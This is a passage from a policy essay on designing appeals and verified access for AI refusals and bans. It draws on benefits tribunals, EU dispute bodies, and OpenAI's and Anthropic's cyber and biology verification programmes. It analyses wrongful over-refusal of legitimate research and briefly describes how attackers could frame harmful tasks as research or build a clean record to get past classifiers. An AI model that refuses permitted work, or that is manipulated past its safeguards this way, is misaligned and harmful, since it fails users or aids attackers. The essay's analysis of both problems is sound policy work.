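Those claimants had faced mandatory reconsideration, the DWP review required before any tribunal appeal since October 2013. Appeals over Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit, were 86% lower in the third quarter of 2014 than a year earlier. A minister presented the fall as a sign that disputes were ending sooner.

DWP also reviewed disputed decisions before 2013. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, appeals used to go to the department, where an official reconsidered the decision. If the official didn't change it, the case went on to the tribunal without any action by the claimant. The main change under the new rules was that the claimant had to ask for a review, wait, and then file a separate appeal.

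Successful reviews are unlikely to account for most of the fall in appeals. In January 2016, the review changed only 16% of decisions on PIP, the disability benefit. Other causes also contributed, since sickness benefit appeals had already begun to fall and assessors may have been finding fewer people fit for work. But appeals over Housing Benefit, which had no compulsory review, did not drop in the same way. The Advisory Committee thought there would probably have been more sickness benefit appeals without the reform, and worried that people with good cases were giving up.

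The details made giving up easy. Claimants had one month to ask for a review. DWP decided whether to accept late requests, which a judge had done before, and claimants could challenge a rejection only through judicial review. Welfare groups reported that helpline staff had told people not to ask for a review without new medical evidence, which the rules didn't require. DWP had no deadline for finishing a review, as its *Freedom of Information request 3801/2014* confirms.

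In 2017, the department disclosed that its performance measure for these reviews was that "80 per cent of the original decisions are to be upheld", according to The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80% of benefits appeals*. In 2016–17 the department upheld 87.5%, according to Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017). A parliamentary committee asked how such a target could fit with finding and correcting mistakes.

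DWP denied that the 80% figure was a target. In a parliamentary answer (*Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*), it described the figure as a way to assess the accuracy of first decisions. In another answer, DWP said it considered each application on its merits and had upheld 81.9% of decisions between April and October 2017.

Even on the department's account, the share of reviews that changed an award was a bad measure of first decisions, because careless reviewing makes those decisions look accurate. In 2019, DWP staff began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during PIP reviews. According to DWP, the share of reviews that changed an award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. The more likely explanation is that the reviews got better, but the old measure would have made it seem that first decisions had got much worse.

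The improvement didn't last, as the share fell between mid-2021 and mid-2022 and was 26% in the three months to April 2026. The department didn't run the change as an experiment, so other causes may have contributed to both the rise and the fall. Still, asking the claimant a question takes little effort, and an AI company could do it inside the conversation.

Groups with quite different aims want to take control of this stage away from DWP. JUSTICE and AJC propose that claimants file one appeal with the tribunal service, which would then prompt DWP to review its decision. The think tank Policy Exchange believes the appeals process has stretched eligibility too far. Its paper *Lapse of Judgment?* recommends moving the review to the Ministry of Justice, where judicial caseworkers could correct errors.

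An AI company can easily adopt the single appeal. When the automated review upholds a refusal, the notice can include a button that sends the same file to the next stage, so the user doesn't have to fill in another form. When the review upholds a ban, the case should move to the next stage automatically. This will send more appeals to human reviewers, and the staffing estimate has to allow for them.

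### Ten American states without reconsideration

In 1999, the US Social Security Administration tried removing its compulsory review, called reconsideration, in ten states (in California, only in part of Los Angeles). People there whose disability claims were denied could go straight to a hearing with a judge. The agency restored reconsideration between January 2019 and March 2020.

After two decades, the Administration had no documented results from the trial. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020) reports that other parts of the trial had changed or ended during that time. When the Social Security Advisory Board (2020), an independent federal adviser, tried to evaluate the restoration, it found that the Administration either lacked the data or had decided not to share them. The inspector general's figures do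 allow some rough calculations.

| Per 100 claims that agencies reconsidered in 2015 | Number |
|---|---:|
| Allowed at reconsideration | 12 |
| Denied, and the claimant did not ask for a hearing | 23 |
| Denied, and the claimant asked for a hearing | 65 |

The Administration put the cost of a reconsideration at $900 and of a hearing at $3,600. Reconsidering 100 claims therefore costs $90,000, so the stage has to prevent 25 hearings to pay for itself. The 12 successful claims prevent only 12 hearings. The stage saves administrative money only if it also leads more than 13 other people to stop appealing. Some of the 23 who stopped would have done so anyway, and about half of the 23 later filed new claims, which cost money too.

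The Administration also forecast that restoring the step would save $3.9 billion over ten years. That estimate covers benefit payments, not staff costs, so the savings would come from paying out less to claimants. The total doesn't separate the ineligible people who would go without benefits from the eligible ones. About 47% of the people whom agencies denied at reconsideration in 2015 eventually received benefits through an appeal or a new claim. This isn't an error rate, because their health or age may have changed by then, but it is far too high to assume that people who stopped after a denial had weak cases.

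The strongest argument for keeping the reconsideration stage was that it reduced total delay. People who won at reconsideration waited an average of 310 days from their first application, compared with 845 days for people who won before a judge in states without the stage. People who lost at reconsideration and then won before a judge waited 79 days longer than winners in those states. Per 100 reconsiderations, the 12 early winners saved a total of about 6,400 days, while the roughly 33 later winners waited a total of about 2,600 days longer.

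That balance has probably reversed. *New Bill Would Make Reconsideration Optional*, by the Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, reports that the average reconsideration took 108.5 days in the 2019 fiscal year and 213.1 days in 2023. It cites an estimate that the stage now adds eight months to an appeal. At that rate, the later winners would lose about 7,900 days, and the early winners would save less than before.

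A first review is worth having if it is fast. An automated review that takes a minute is worthwhile even if it reverses few refusals, but a first review by a human with a queue of several weeks would mostly delay people whom a later stage will have to help anyway.

The RECON Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026 and still in committee in mid-June, would let claimants skip reconsideration. Jon Dubin, a law professor who has represented claimants for nearly 30 years, argued in *Dubin Statement for the Record* for abolishing reconsideration in every state and spending the money on the other stages. Making it optional seems better, because a claimant with a new medical report may be approved quickly at that stage.

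### What hearings add

Most successful reconsiderations result from new information. In the inspector general's sample of 100, additional medical evidence was the main reason in 63 cases, and the second examiner simply disagreed with the first in only 13. The others mostly involved someone who had reached an older age category or whose illness had by then lasted long enough.

British judges gave a similar account of their own reversals in 2012. Where they recorded a reason, it was convincing spoken evidence from the claimant in 63% of cases, a different view of much the same facts in 23%, new documents in 13%, and a misapplied law or a serious error in a medical report in 1%. These shares are approximate because judges could pick only one reason and gave none in 36% of cases. They suggest that officials mostly went wrong because they lacked information, which they would not have found by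 rereading the file.

A company can't hold a hearing over every refusal, but it can let the reviewer and the user exchange a few messages. For a ban based on apparent intent, a live conversation is worth the expense. A developer can explain in two minutes that a month of malware requests came from a university course, and the reviewer can ask about anything that sounds wrong.

People who have help at a hearing win more often. In Britain, tribunal appellants with support were about 34% more likely to succeed than those without. In the United States, judges allowed claims from people with representatives at nearly three times the rate of others, according to GAO. This may be partly because representatives choose stronger cases. American disability lawyers have a reason to do so, since they usually get paid only if the claim succeeds.

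At reconsideration, where an examiner works from the file, representation made no visible difference. In the inspector general's samples, 64 of the 100 successful claimants and 63 of the 100 unsuccessful ones had a representative. Perhaps representatives help most when they can talk to the person deciding the case, or perhaps lawyers screen their cases more strictly before a hearing. For AI appeals, the figures give some support to a short written form that people can complete alone, with help available for bans. A university or employer could represent its members.

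Hearings also make the result depend on who decides. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges, after allowing for differences in claimants and hearing offices. The variation narrowed between 2007 and 2015. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reports that this was attributed to better quality checks and training.

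With hundreds of reviewers, an AI company would face the same problem. It can assign cases at random, give some to two reviewers without telling them, and retrain reviewers whose decisions are far from the average. It should also send a repeated appeal back to the same reviewer unless there is a complaint about that reviewer. Otherwise, users will learn to refile until they reach someone lenient.

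### Europe's outside bodies

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets social media users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, either after the platform rejects their complaint or without complaining to it first. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. Platforms pay the fees, and the service is free or nearly free to users. Platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the decisions.

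Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre issued 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Where its staff could see the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. Overall, 88% of decisions went in the user's favour, but that figure is easy to misread because most of those decisions were defaults.

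Default decisions were most common for suspended accounts. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, and by March 2026 it had been able to review the content in fewer than 150. In some cases the platforms said they couldn't find the material, and in others they sent only the user's profile text. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

Winning an appeal often changed nothing, either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, has the most detailed figures, which come from User Rights, a German body. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors' company sells moderation software, so all would gain if the system grew. They report that the disputed content ended up as User Rights thought it should in about 90% of cases on TikTok and 13% on Meta's platforms. People who complained about Meta got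 what they wanted less than 7% of the time.

RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported a much better figure for Meta, saying that by August 2025 the company had carried out about half of the Appeals Centre's decisions against it. But that figure covers only the cases in which Meta replied.

The stage that works best comes before any ruling, when User Rights sends the complaint to the platform and the platform can change its decision at once. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The prospect of an outside ruling seems to make some companies review their own decisions more carefully, although some may just want to avoid the trouble of defending them.

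An outside body for AI refusals would need stronger powers to get the file. It could not use the same default, because a company's failure to answer can't justify releasing instructions for making a toxin. A safer default would refund the user and restore a suspended account with its ordinary safeguards. This would give the company a reason to respond without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

Such a body can handle only a limited number of appeals. The Appeals Centre received about 34 eligible disputes a day and took 65 days on average to decide one. An AI service with 10,000 appeals a day would send it a year's worth of cases in about 30 hours. The last stage therefore suits bans, long runs of blocks and a few test cases that could settle what a rule means.

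Organisations can bring those test cases. Three civil society groups sent the Appeals Centre disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned 68% of the more than 1,000 decisions it could review, though it knew of only a handful of those cases in which the platform had complied. The groups also used the results as evidence of wider failures, which a single complaint couldn't have shown. A society of virologists could do the same with blocks that no single member would find worth appealing.

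### How far European law reaches a refused chat

Under Article 20 of the same Act, qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints made to the platform itself, and platforms can't make those decisions by automated means alone. If this applied to AI refusals, a company could not make the automated second look final, even for homework requests.

Articles 20 and 21 probably don't apply to most refusals. They cover online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request, while a private answer from a chatbot reaches one person. Features for publishing or sharing conversations come closer to the definition. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and treats others as outside it. For the services within the Act, the report describes measures that include action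 against accounts, so a ban connected with a publishing or sharing feature is more likely to qualify for these protections than a blocked question.

Even for social media, it is unsettled which disputes the Act covers. User Rights turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those it turned away seemed to fall outside Article 21. YouTube still maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

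Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It applies whether or not anything is published. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

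A single fallback on a homework question is not nearly significant enough, but an automated ban that cuts a developer off from paying customers could well be. The virologist's case falls between these, because no single block affects her much but a standing restriction on her account might.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If an AI company's assessment of an account largely determines which requests the user can make, a court could treat that assessment as a decision too. The user would then have a right to reach a person about the assessment, even though no law gave her that right for the refusals it caused.

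## Verifying who is asking before a refusal happens

Some appeals can't succeed however carefully the reviewer reads them. Someone who asks an AI model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the flaws, or may have stolen the code and want to break into the system that runs it. OpenAI gave this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), where it admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had also hindered honest work.

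Biology has the same problem. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Skilled attackers exploit this by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

If honest people and attackers send the same words, a second reviewer who sees only the text can apply the rule again but can't tell who is asking or why. A company can ask for this information after each refusal, or it can check it once in advance and grant verified access.

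Suppose 1,000 people send an identical request and ten of them are attackers. A company that looks only at the text must answer all of them or none. Now suppose it checks identities and affiliations, and 90% of the honest people pass but only 10% of the attackers do. It approves 891 honest people and one attacker, so the share of attackers among those it answers falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But it also rejects 99 honest people and nine attackers, so about 92% of those who fail the check are honest. This happens because honest people far outnumber attackers, which is also why most of a good classifier's blocks can be wrong. People therefore need to be able to appeal a failed check as well as a refusal.

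### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for cybersecurity

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
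|---|---|---|
| Tiers for individuals | Blue only, for adults | Defense Access only |
| Tiers for organisations | Blue and Red | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, depending on the plan |
| Checks on an individual | Identity, a paid plan, a physical security key | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, a paid plan, a description of the work |
| Work the lowest tier covers | Analysing malware, sorting vulnerabilities, testing patches | Much the same, including confirming that a vulnerability is real |
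| Work that needs a higher tier | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) |
| After a rejection | Another attempt, if the system offers one | A new application after seven days |

According to OpenAI, an individual approved for Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organisation has Red approval. Approval also has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on for the request, so an approved user may appeal a block that happened only because the setting was off.

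Organisations must provide more evidence. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must show that its employer has a security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and that its testers are skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

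Neither programme removes all safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic) and mass destruction of data in every tier, and its ordinary biology safeguards still apply to approved security researchers. OpenAI allows work only on systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers will still block some work that a user's tier allows. Verified users will therefore still need appeals, but reviewers will already have facts they would otherwise have to ask for.

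Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers rejected applicants an appeal. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a final verification failure or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after a week with stronger evidence and will give them a decision. Reapplying is close to an appeal in practice, but it starts a new case instead of correcting the old one, and Anthropic doesn't promise to tell applicants what was wrong with the first application.

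An organisation can also fail verification for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the organisation's main line of business, whether it could be legally compelled to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so it could turn down a hobbyist who is honest about her identity and accept a bank.

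### Verified access in biology

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. A virologist whose question falls back to a weaker model on Fable could therefore get the stronger model's answer on Mythos, because Anthropic has checked her organisation.

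Anthropic describes the programme as one for organisations that do legitimate life sciences research. It began by invitation. When Fable 5.1 was new, R&D World reported that Anthropic had developed the programme with the US government and was admitting selected American organisations. Life sciences researchers can now apply, but Anthropic's product page doesn't mention an appeal for applicants the company rejects.

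OpenAI's biology programme also depends on affiliation. *Trusted access for life sciences* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose that fits its mission. These requirements give the company someone to hold responsible if an approved user misuses the model. But they may exclude a retired virologist with forty years of publications while letting a new laboratory assistant get access through an employer.

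### Gold carding: trust based on past decisions

Health insurers and some American states have tried another kind of advance trust, called gold carding. If nearly all of a doctor's past requests for prior authorization met the insurer's criteria, she no longer has to request it.

Texas passed the best-known gold-carding law in 2021. It required insurers to exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a particular service if they had approved at least 90% of her requests for it over six months. The state's rules required at least five requests in that period. Early state data showed that only about 3% of doctors and other providers had earned an exemption. Many doctors didn't request any one service from any one insurer often enough to qualify. In 2025, Texas lengthened the period to a year.

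The test is also unreliable for doctors who make few requests. A doctor with only five requests needs all five approved, because four out of five is only 80%. If 90% of her requests deserve approval, she has a 59% chance of qualifying, and if 70% do, she has a 17% chance.

There is little good evidence on how gold cards affect spending or patients' health. The doctors who qualify were already getting nearly all their requests approved, so exempting them saves paperwork but can't prevent many wrongful denials. Insurers worry that doctors will order more unnecessary care once nobody checks. Texas lets an insurer review a random sample of five to 20 of an exempt doctor's claims and withdraw the exemption if fewer than 90% met the insurer's criteria. With a sample of 20, a doctor whose claims meet the criteria 95% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of losing the exemption, and one whose claims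 meet them 85% of the time has about a 40% chance of keeping it.

The doctor can appeal a withdrawal to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. Neither Daybreak nor the Cyber Verification Program offers anything similar to users who lose access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies.

An AI company could copy gold carding by loosening a classifier for users whose blocked requests had nearly always turned out to be harmless. This would help the biologist whom the service had wrongly refused 200 times, without making her upload a passport. The company would have to count blocks that an audit found wrong in users' favor, because if it counted only the requests the classifier allowed, the people it misjudged most often would look least trustworthy.

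But the comparison with medicine fails when a single mistake can be catastrophic. An insurer that trusts the wrong doctor pays for some unnecessary scans, and its losses grow roughly in line with the doctor's error rate. An attacker can ask 300 harmless questions to earn an exemption and then ask a harmful one. Even if those 300 were a random sample of the user's requests, a clean record would still be consistent with up to about 1% of the user's requests being harmful. A good record can therefore justify fewer fallbacks on clinical questions or routine code, but not help with growing a dangerous virus.

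### When to verify a person and when to review a request

Applying for verification is worthwhile for people who expect many refusals. If applying takes $60 worth of effort, succeeds 90% of the time and saves $2 for each refusal it prevents, applicants break even on average at about 33 refusals. A nursing student with one question about botulinum toxin would be better served by a quick automated appeal.

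The same goes for urgent requests. A hospital doctor who needs an answer about a patient tonight can't wait for Anthropic to review an access application. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, down from seven business days in early October. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews currently take longer because of high demand.

An appeal usually shows a reviewer one conversation, whereas verification can link a person's legal name and face to everything they do on the account. Anthropic also requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An honest researcher may have good reason to avoid this, for example if she studies her own government's surveillance software. But a verified user doesn't have to explain a confidential project to a stranger after every block.

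A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. A stolen one may give an attacker thousands of answers, while a wrongly granted appeal gives only one. This helps explain why OpenAI insists on a physical key from which nobody can copy the sign-in credential, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone. Anthropic currently requires API keys under Defense Access to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. It will stop accepting API keys for the programme on December 15, 2026.

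These controls protect the account, but they don't show what its owner intends. An approved employee can still misuse the access or use it to answer a colleague's questions. Anthropic's Enterprise plans let a company limit Defense Access to its security staff, but on Team plans it covers every user. Continued monitoring is therefore necessary on both plans.

Both companies' rules exclude some people with legitimate work:

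- OpenAI rejects applicants under 18, which rules out many students who are learning security through competitions.
- Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive cybersecurity tiers, however strong their record.
- Daybreak isn't available in every region. An applicant in an unsupported one can keep using ChatGPT, but no document will get her approved.
- People who use OpenAI's models through another company's app can't benefit, because OpenAI forbids approved organisations to extend Daybreak to their customers. Anthropic is more flexible here, since users of some outside platforms built on Claude can apply for its two lower tiers.

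Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders can use the best tools. A large bank can probably buy comparable help elsewhere or complain to an account manager. An unpaid maintainer of widely used open-source software may have neither option, although many organisations depend on her to fix flaws.

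Vouching could help some of these people. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a subscription in which a verified principal investigator, who heads a laboratory, can add its researchers. The plan concerns subscriptions and usage rather than looser safeguards, but the same arrangement could give students supervised access. The investigator would be responsible for what they did and could lose access for adding people carelessly. People without an institution would still need an appeal they could win without joining a programme.

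### Refused both the task and the verification

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, shows how someone can pass an identity check and still not get access. The poster worked in security at a large company and wanted access for personal research. The check, run by an outside service called Persona, succeeded, but OpenAI's page still showed a message that either it could not verify the poster's identity or the account was ineligible. The page also suggested trying again, which the poster did four or five times. A staff member replied that the programme "does not support retries or appeals", although OpenAI's current help page allows another attempt when the system offers one.

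The poster suspected a bug, perhaps caused by having first applied as an organisation by mistake. A colleague on the same team had got through after several tries on different devices, and Anthropic had approved the poster instantly. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason that it didn't disclose. But OpenAI has removed access by mistake before. Because of its own technical error, some individual Daybreak Blue users lost access. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. Someone who had done nothing wrong could lose access for good if the requirements had become stricter since she first qualified.

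Suppose an independent researcher finds that her home router crashes when it reads a malformed update file. She asks a model to help her confirm whether an attacker could use the crash to take control of the router. A classifier blocks the request. She appeals, and the reviewer replies that the answer depends on who she is, so she should get verified. She applies and is turned down without explanation. Support can't help, and her appeal is stuck because each process is waiting for the other.

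The company should start by finding out what kind of rejection she received, because each kind needs a different remedy.

| Reason for the rejection | What could change it | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her name or photo didn't match | A second document | Have a person compare the documents |
| A technical fault or duplicate application | The company's own logs | Correct the record without asking her to reapply |
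| Her age, country or plan | Proof that the company has the fact wrong | Tell her the rule, so that she stops trying |
| Suspected misuse | Her explanation of the activity | Have someone who didn't make the first decision review it |

Telling an applicant that her photo was unreadable or that a second application exists would help an attacker very little. If the company linked her account to a banned one, it might have to withhold the details, but it could still tell her that it suspects misuse and let her respond.

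The reviewer of the router request shouldn't treat the failed verification as proof of bad intent. In the earlier example, failing the check raised the chance that someone was an attacker from 1% to about 8%, which justifies more care but not a presumption of guilt. A failure caused by a software fault shouldn't count against the requester at all.

A passport wouldn't settle her request anyway, because it doesn't show whether she may test the router. The manufacturer's published rules may be better evidence. If it runs a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, the rules may allow anyone to test a router they own. The researcher could add a receipt for the router and a past report that credits her by name. The reviewer could then permit this one test for 30 days, while the company keeps a log and her account's other safeguards stay in place. The risk would be limited because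 the permission wouldn't cover other people's routers or other kinds of attack.

If the evidence is too weak for that, the reviewer can still reverse part of the refusal. The model could explain what probably causes the crash, suggest a repair and help her write a report to the manufacturer, without producing a working attack. The manufacturer's security team, if it has verified access, could then finish the test.

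Meanwhile, a staff member who can correct the record should examine the failed verification within two days, Anthropic's existing target for new Defense Access applications. If a duplicate application caused the failure, the company should remove it, finish her original application and run the blocked request again. If her country caused it, she cannot qualify under the present rules, and permission for a single project may be the only way for her to get the test done.

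## How benefits agencies used appeal results to improve first decisions

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the original decision-maker is likely to make the same mistake again if they never learn what was wrong. Benefits agencies have had decades to find out whether decision-makers learn from having their decisions reversed. The results are mostly discouraging, although one American programme may have had some success.

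Software makes the first decisions at an AI company, so the agencies' experience is most relevant to the people who write the rules, set the thresholds and review the harder appeals.

### Why sending cases back taught judges little

The Appeals Council handles appeals of decisions by the Social Security Administration's disability judges. It can refuse to review a case, decide it, or remand it (send it back for a new decision). Federal courts can also remand cases.

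By the early 2000s, the Administration had found that the reasons for remands stayed largely the same and that remands had done little to change how judges worked, even though each remand explains what was wrong with a decision and should have helped judges avoid common mistakes. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) describe this finding in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

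Part of the problem, according to *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015), was that nobody had recorded recurring mistakes in a form that a computer could count. Council members knew from experience which mistakes kept recurring, but without counts they couldn't get training or policy changed. Delay probably made things worse, since judges were each deciding about 500 cases a year in 2018 and might not remember a case that came back months later.

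### What the Appeals Council recorded, and what judges saw

In March 2008, the Council's staff began filling in an electronic form for each disability case they reviewed. Council members had mapped the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes, and the form helped staff check whether the judge had followed a proper path through it. The various versions of the form contained more than 500 questions, but each case needed only some of them. From 2009, staff also recorded why courts sent cases back.

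In fiscal year 2011, the Council also began drawing random samples of unappealed decisions. It sampled between about 3,500 and 7,100 cases a year, but most were awards. In 2015 it still only hoped to sample unappealed denials, which are the closest equivalent to uncontested AI refusals.

Judges could see their own output and remands in an online tool called "How MI Doing". The Council was linking the tool to short training modules on particular errors. Each module explained the rule, how judges commonly misapplied it and how to avoid the mistake. By 2012 the Council had identified 170 types of error. If a judge's decisions looked unusual in the data, staff could examine 60 or more of them and report to managers. These reviews normally didn't change any claimant's result.

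Sometimes the data showed that nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy. The Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear, so the Administration clarified some of its rules. An AI company could make the same distinction. It should talk to a reviewer who keeps upholding blocks on textbook questions, but rewrite its guidance if most reviewers do this.

### How much credit the feedback deserves

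Ray and Lubbers report the following changes. The last row multiplies the two rows above it.

| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judges' appealable decisions that claimants took to the Council | 39.5% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Council decisions that sent the case back to a judge | 21.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Appealable Council decisions that claimants took to court | 16.2% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
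| Court remands, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| Court remands per 100 appealable Council decisions | 8.0 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

The Council's remand rate fell by a third, but the Council decides when to remand, so the fall could mean judges improved or the Council became less strict. Its staff were also working faster, completing about 146 reviews per employee in 2013, up from 100 in 2011, and may have missed more errors.

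Courts provide a more independent check. Their remand rate fell sharply until 2013, then rose most of the way back in a single year. This rate is also imperfect, because it compares each year's remands with that year's new cases, and many of the remands must have come from cases filed earlier. By the measure in the table's last row, courts sent back about a sixth fewer decisions in 2014 than in 2010.

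Nobody knows how much of that improvement came from the feedback, because the Administration had no comparison group and made other changes in the same years. It gave judges a new electronic tool for working through claims, limited how many cases they could decide, and monitored judges with unusual records more closely. Ray and Lubbers also had some stake in the system's success. Ray was a senior member of the Council who had helped build it, and Lubbers was advising the Administrative Conference, whose recommendations had encouraged it.

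The figures are consistent with a modest benefit. The programme's best idea was probably to link each remand to a specific lesson, because a judge who learns only that a decision was remanded still has to work out what to do differently.

### A randomised test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) denies them benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board ran the quality review programme mentioned earlier, which allowed a much stronger test. It picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random, and staff attorneys checked them for legal errors. If the attorneys found one, they sent the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

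Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this random selection to measure the programme's effect in data on nearly 600,000 cases. Random selection made the checked and unchecked cases alike on average, including in difficulty and in which judge handled them. If the checks worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the checked decisions, and the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims should have overturned or returned fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

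The programme could hardly have had a large effect, because the attorneys approved nearly every draft. The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91% to 95%. At 94%, the attorneys would object to six drafts in every 100, so at most six would change even if judges followed every memorandum.

SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the court found defective reasoning six times as often as the attorneys did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had called error-free, the court overturned or returned about three quarters of them. The sixfold difference is better evidence that the standard was too lenient, because the attorneys and the court judged the same cases, while the three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal.

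The programme was supposed to find errors but also to show that there were few. *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019) reports that the Board quoted its accuracy rate to Congress and the public, and that such measures affected its funding. A stricter attorney would have improved individual decisions but made the Board look worse. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, said the office's best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

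The study does not rule out that judges who received a memorandum may have applied its lesson to later cases, most of which nobody checked. Checked and unchecked decisions would then have improved together, and comparing them would not reveal the improvement. An AI company can avoid this problem by randomising reviewers instead of cases. With the 170 reviewers in the earlier staffing example, it could send detailed feedback to 85 of them for three months. A panel that didn't know who had received the feedback could then re-decide a sample of cases from both groups.

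### When the decision-maker rejects the reviewer's standard

*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, reported that the court had wholly or partly returned over 80% of appealed Board decisions in recent years. About three quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not explained its decision adequately. Board officials had an argument for discounting these rulings. They said that the law doesn't define an adequate explanation, so the court can return almost any decision, and that lawyers for the two sides often agree to return a case before a judge has examined it.

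The Board was right that a returned case doesn't prove the veteran should have won. But court officials told GAO that agreements to return a case generally acknowledge a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. Either way, the Board has to redo the work, and cases returned by the court made up almost 14% of its workload in fiscal year 2022.

For the Board's main measure of quality, its attorneys counted an error only if most of the team agreed that it was "undebatable". This standard protected judges from petty criticism, but it also excluded most complaints about weak reasoning, the court's most common objection, because people can nearly always debate whether an explanation is good enough.

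Poor records made it even harder for the Board to learn from the court. Because it was short of staff, the Board didn't track why the court returned cases in the 2020 fiscal year or for half of 2022. Among the errors the Board's attorneys found, the share involving cases it had no authority to decide fell from about 20% to 4% in 2022, but officials didn't know why, so they couldn't repeat whatever had worked.

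The Board has since made some changes, according to later updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). Judges now have ten days to say whether they will correct an error the attorneys found, and they get a monthly report on their decisions that the court has returned. The Board has also renamed its accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate". But in 2025 GAO was still waiting for a plan to study the causes of common errors, and the Board rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether judges decide consistently.

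The Social Security Administration had a longer dispute with the courts. Ray and Lubbers recount that it at first declined to adopt appeals courts' interpretations of the law, because Congress had told it to run a uniform national programme. Courts responded by certifying large class actions that forced it to decide many claims again. The Administration eventually agreed to follow such rulings in most circumstances, and in 1996 it gave its own judges detailed instructions on how to explain their decisions. The instructions were not enough to change what hundreds of judges did, and courts kept returning cases at a high rate, now because judges were not following them.

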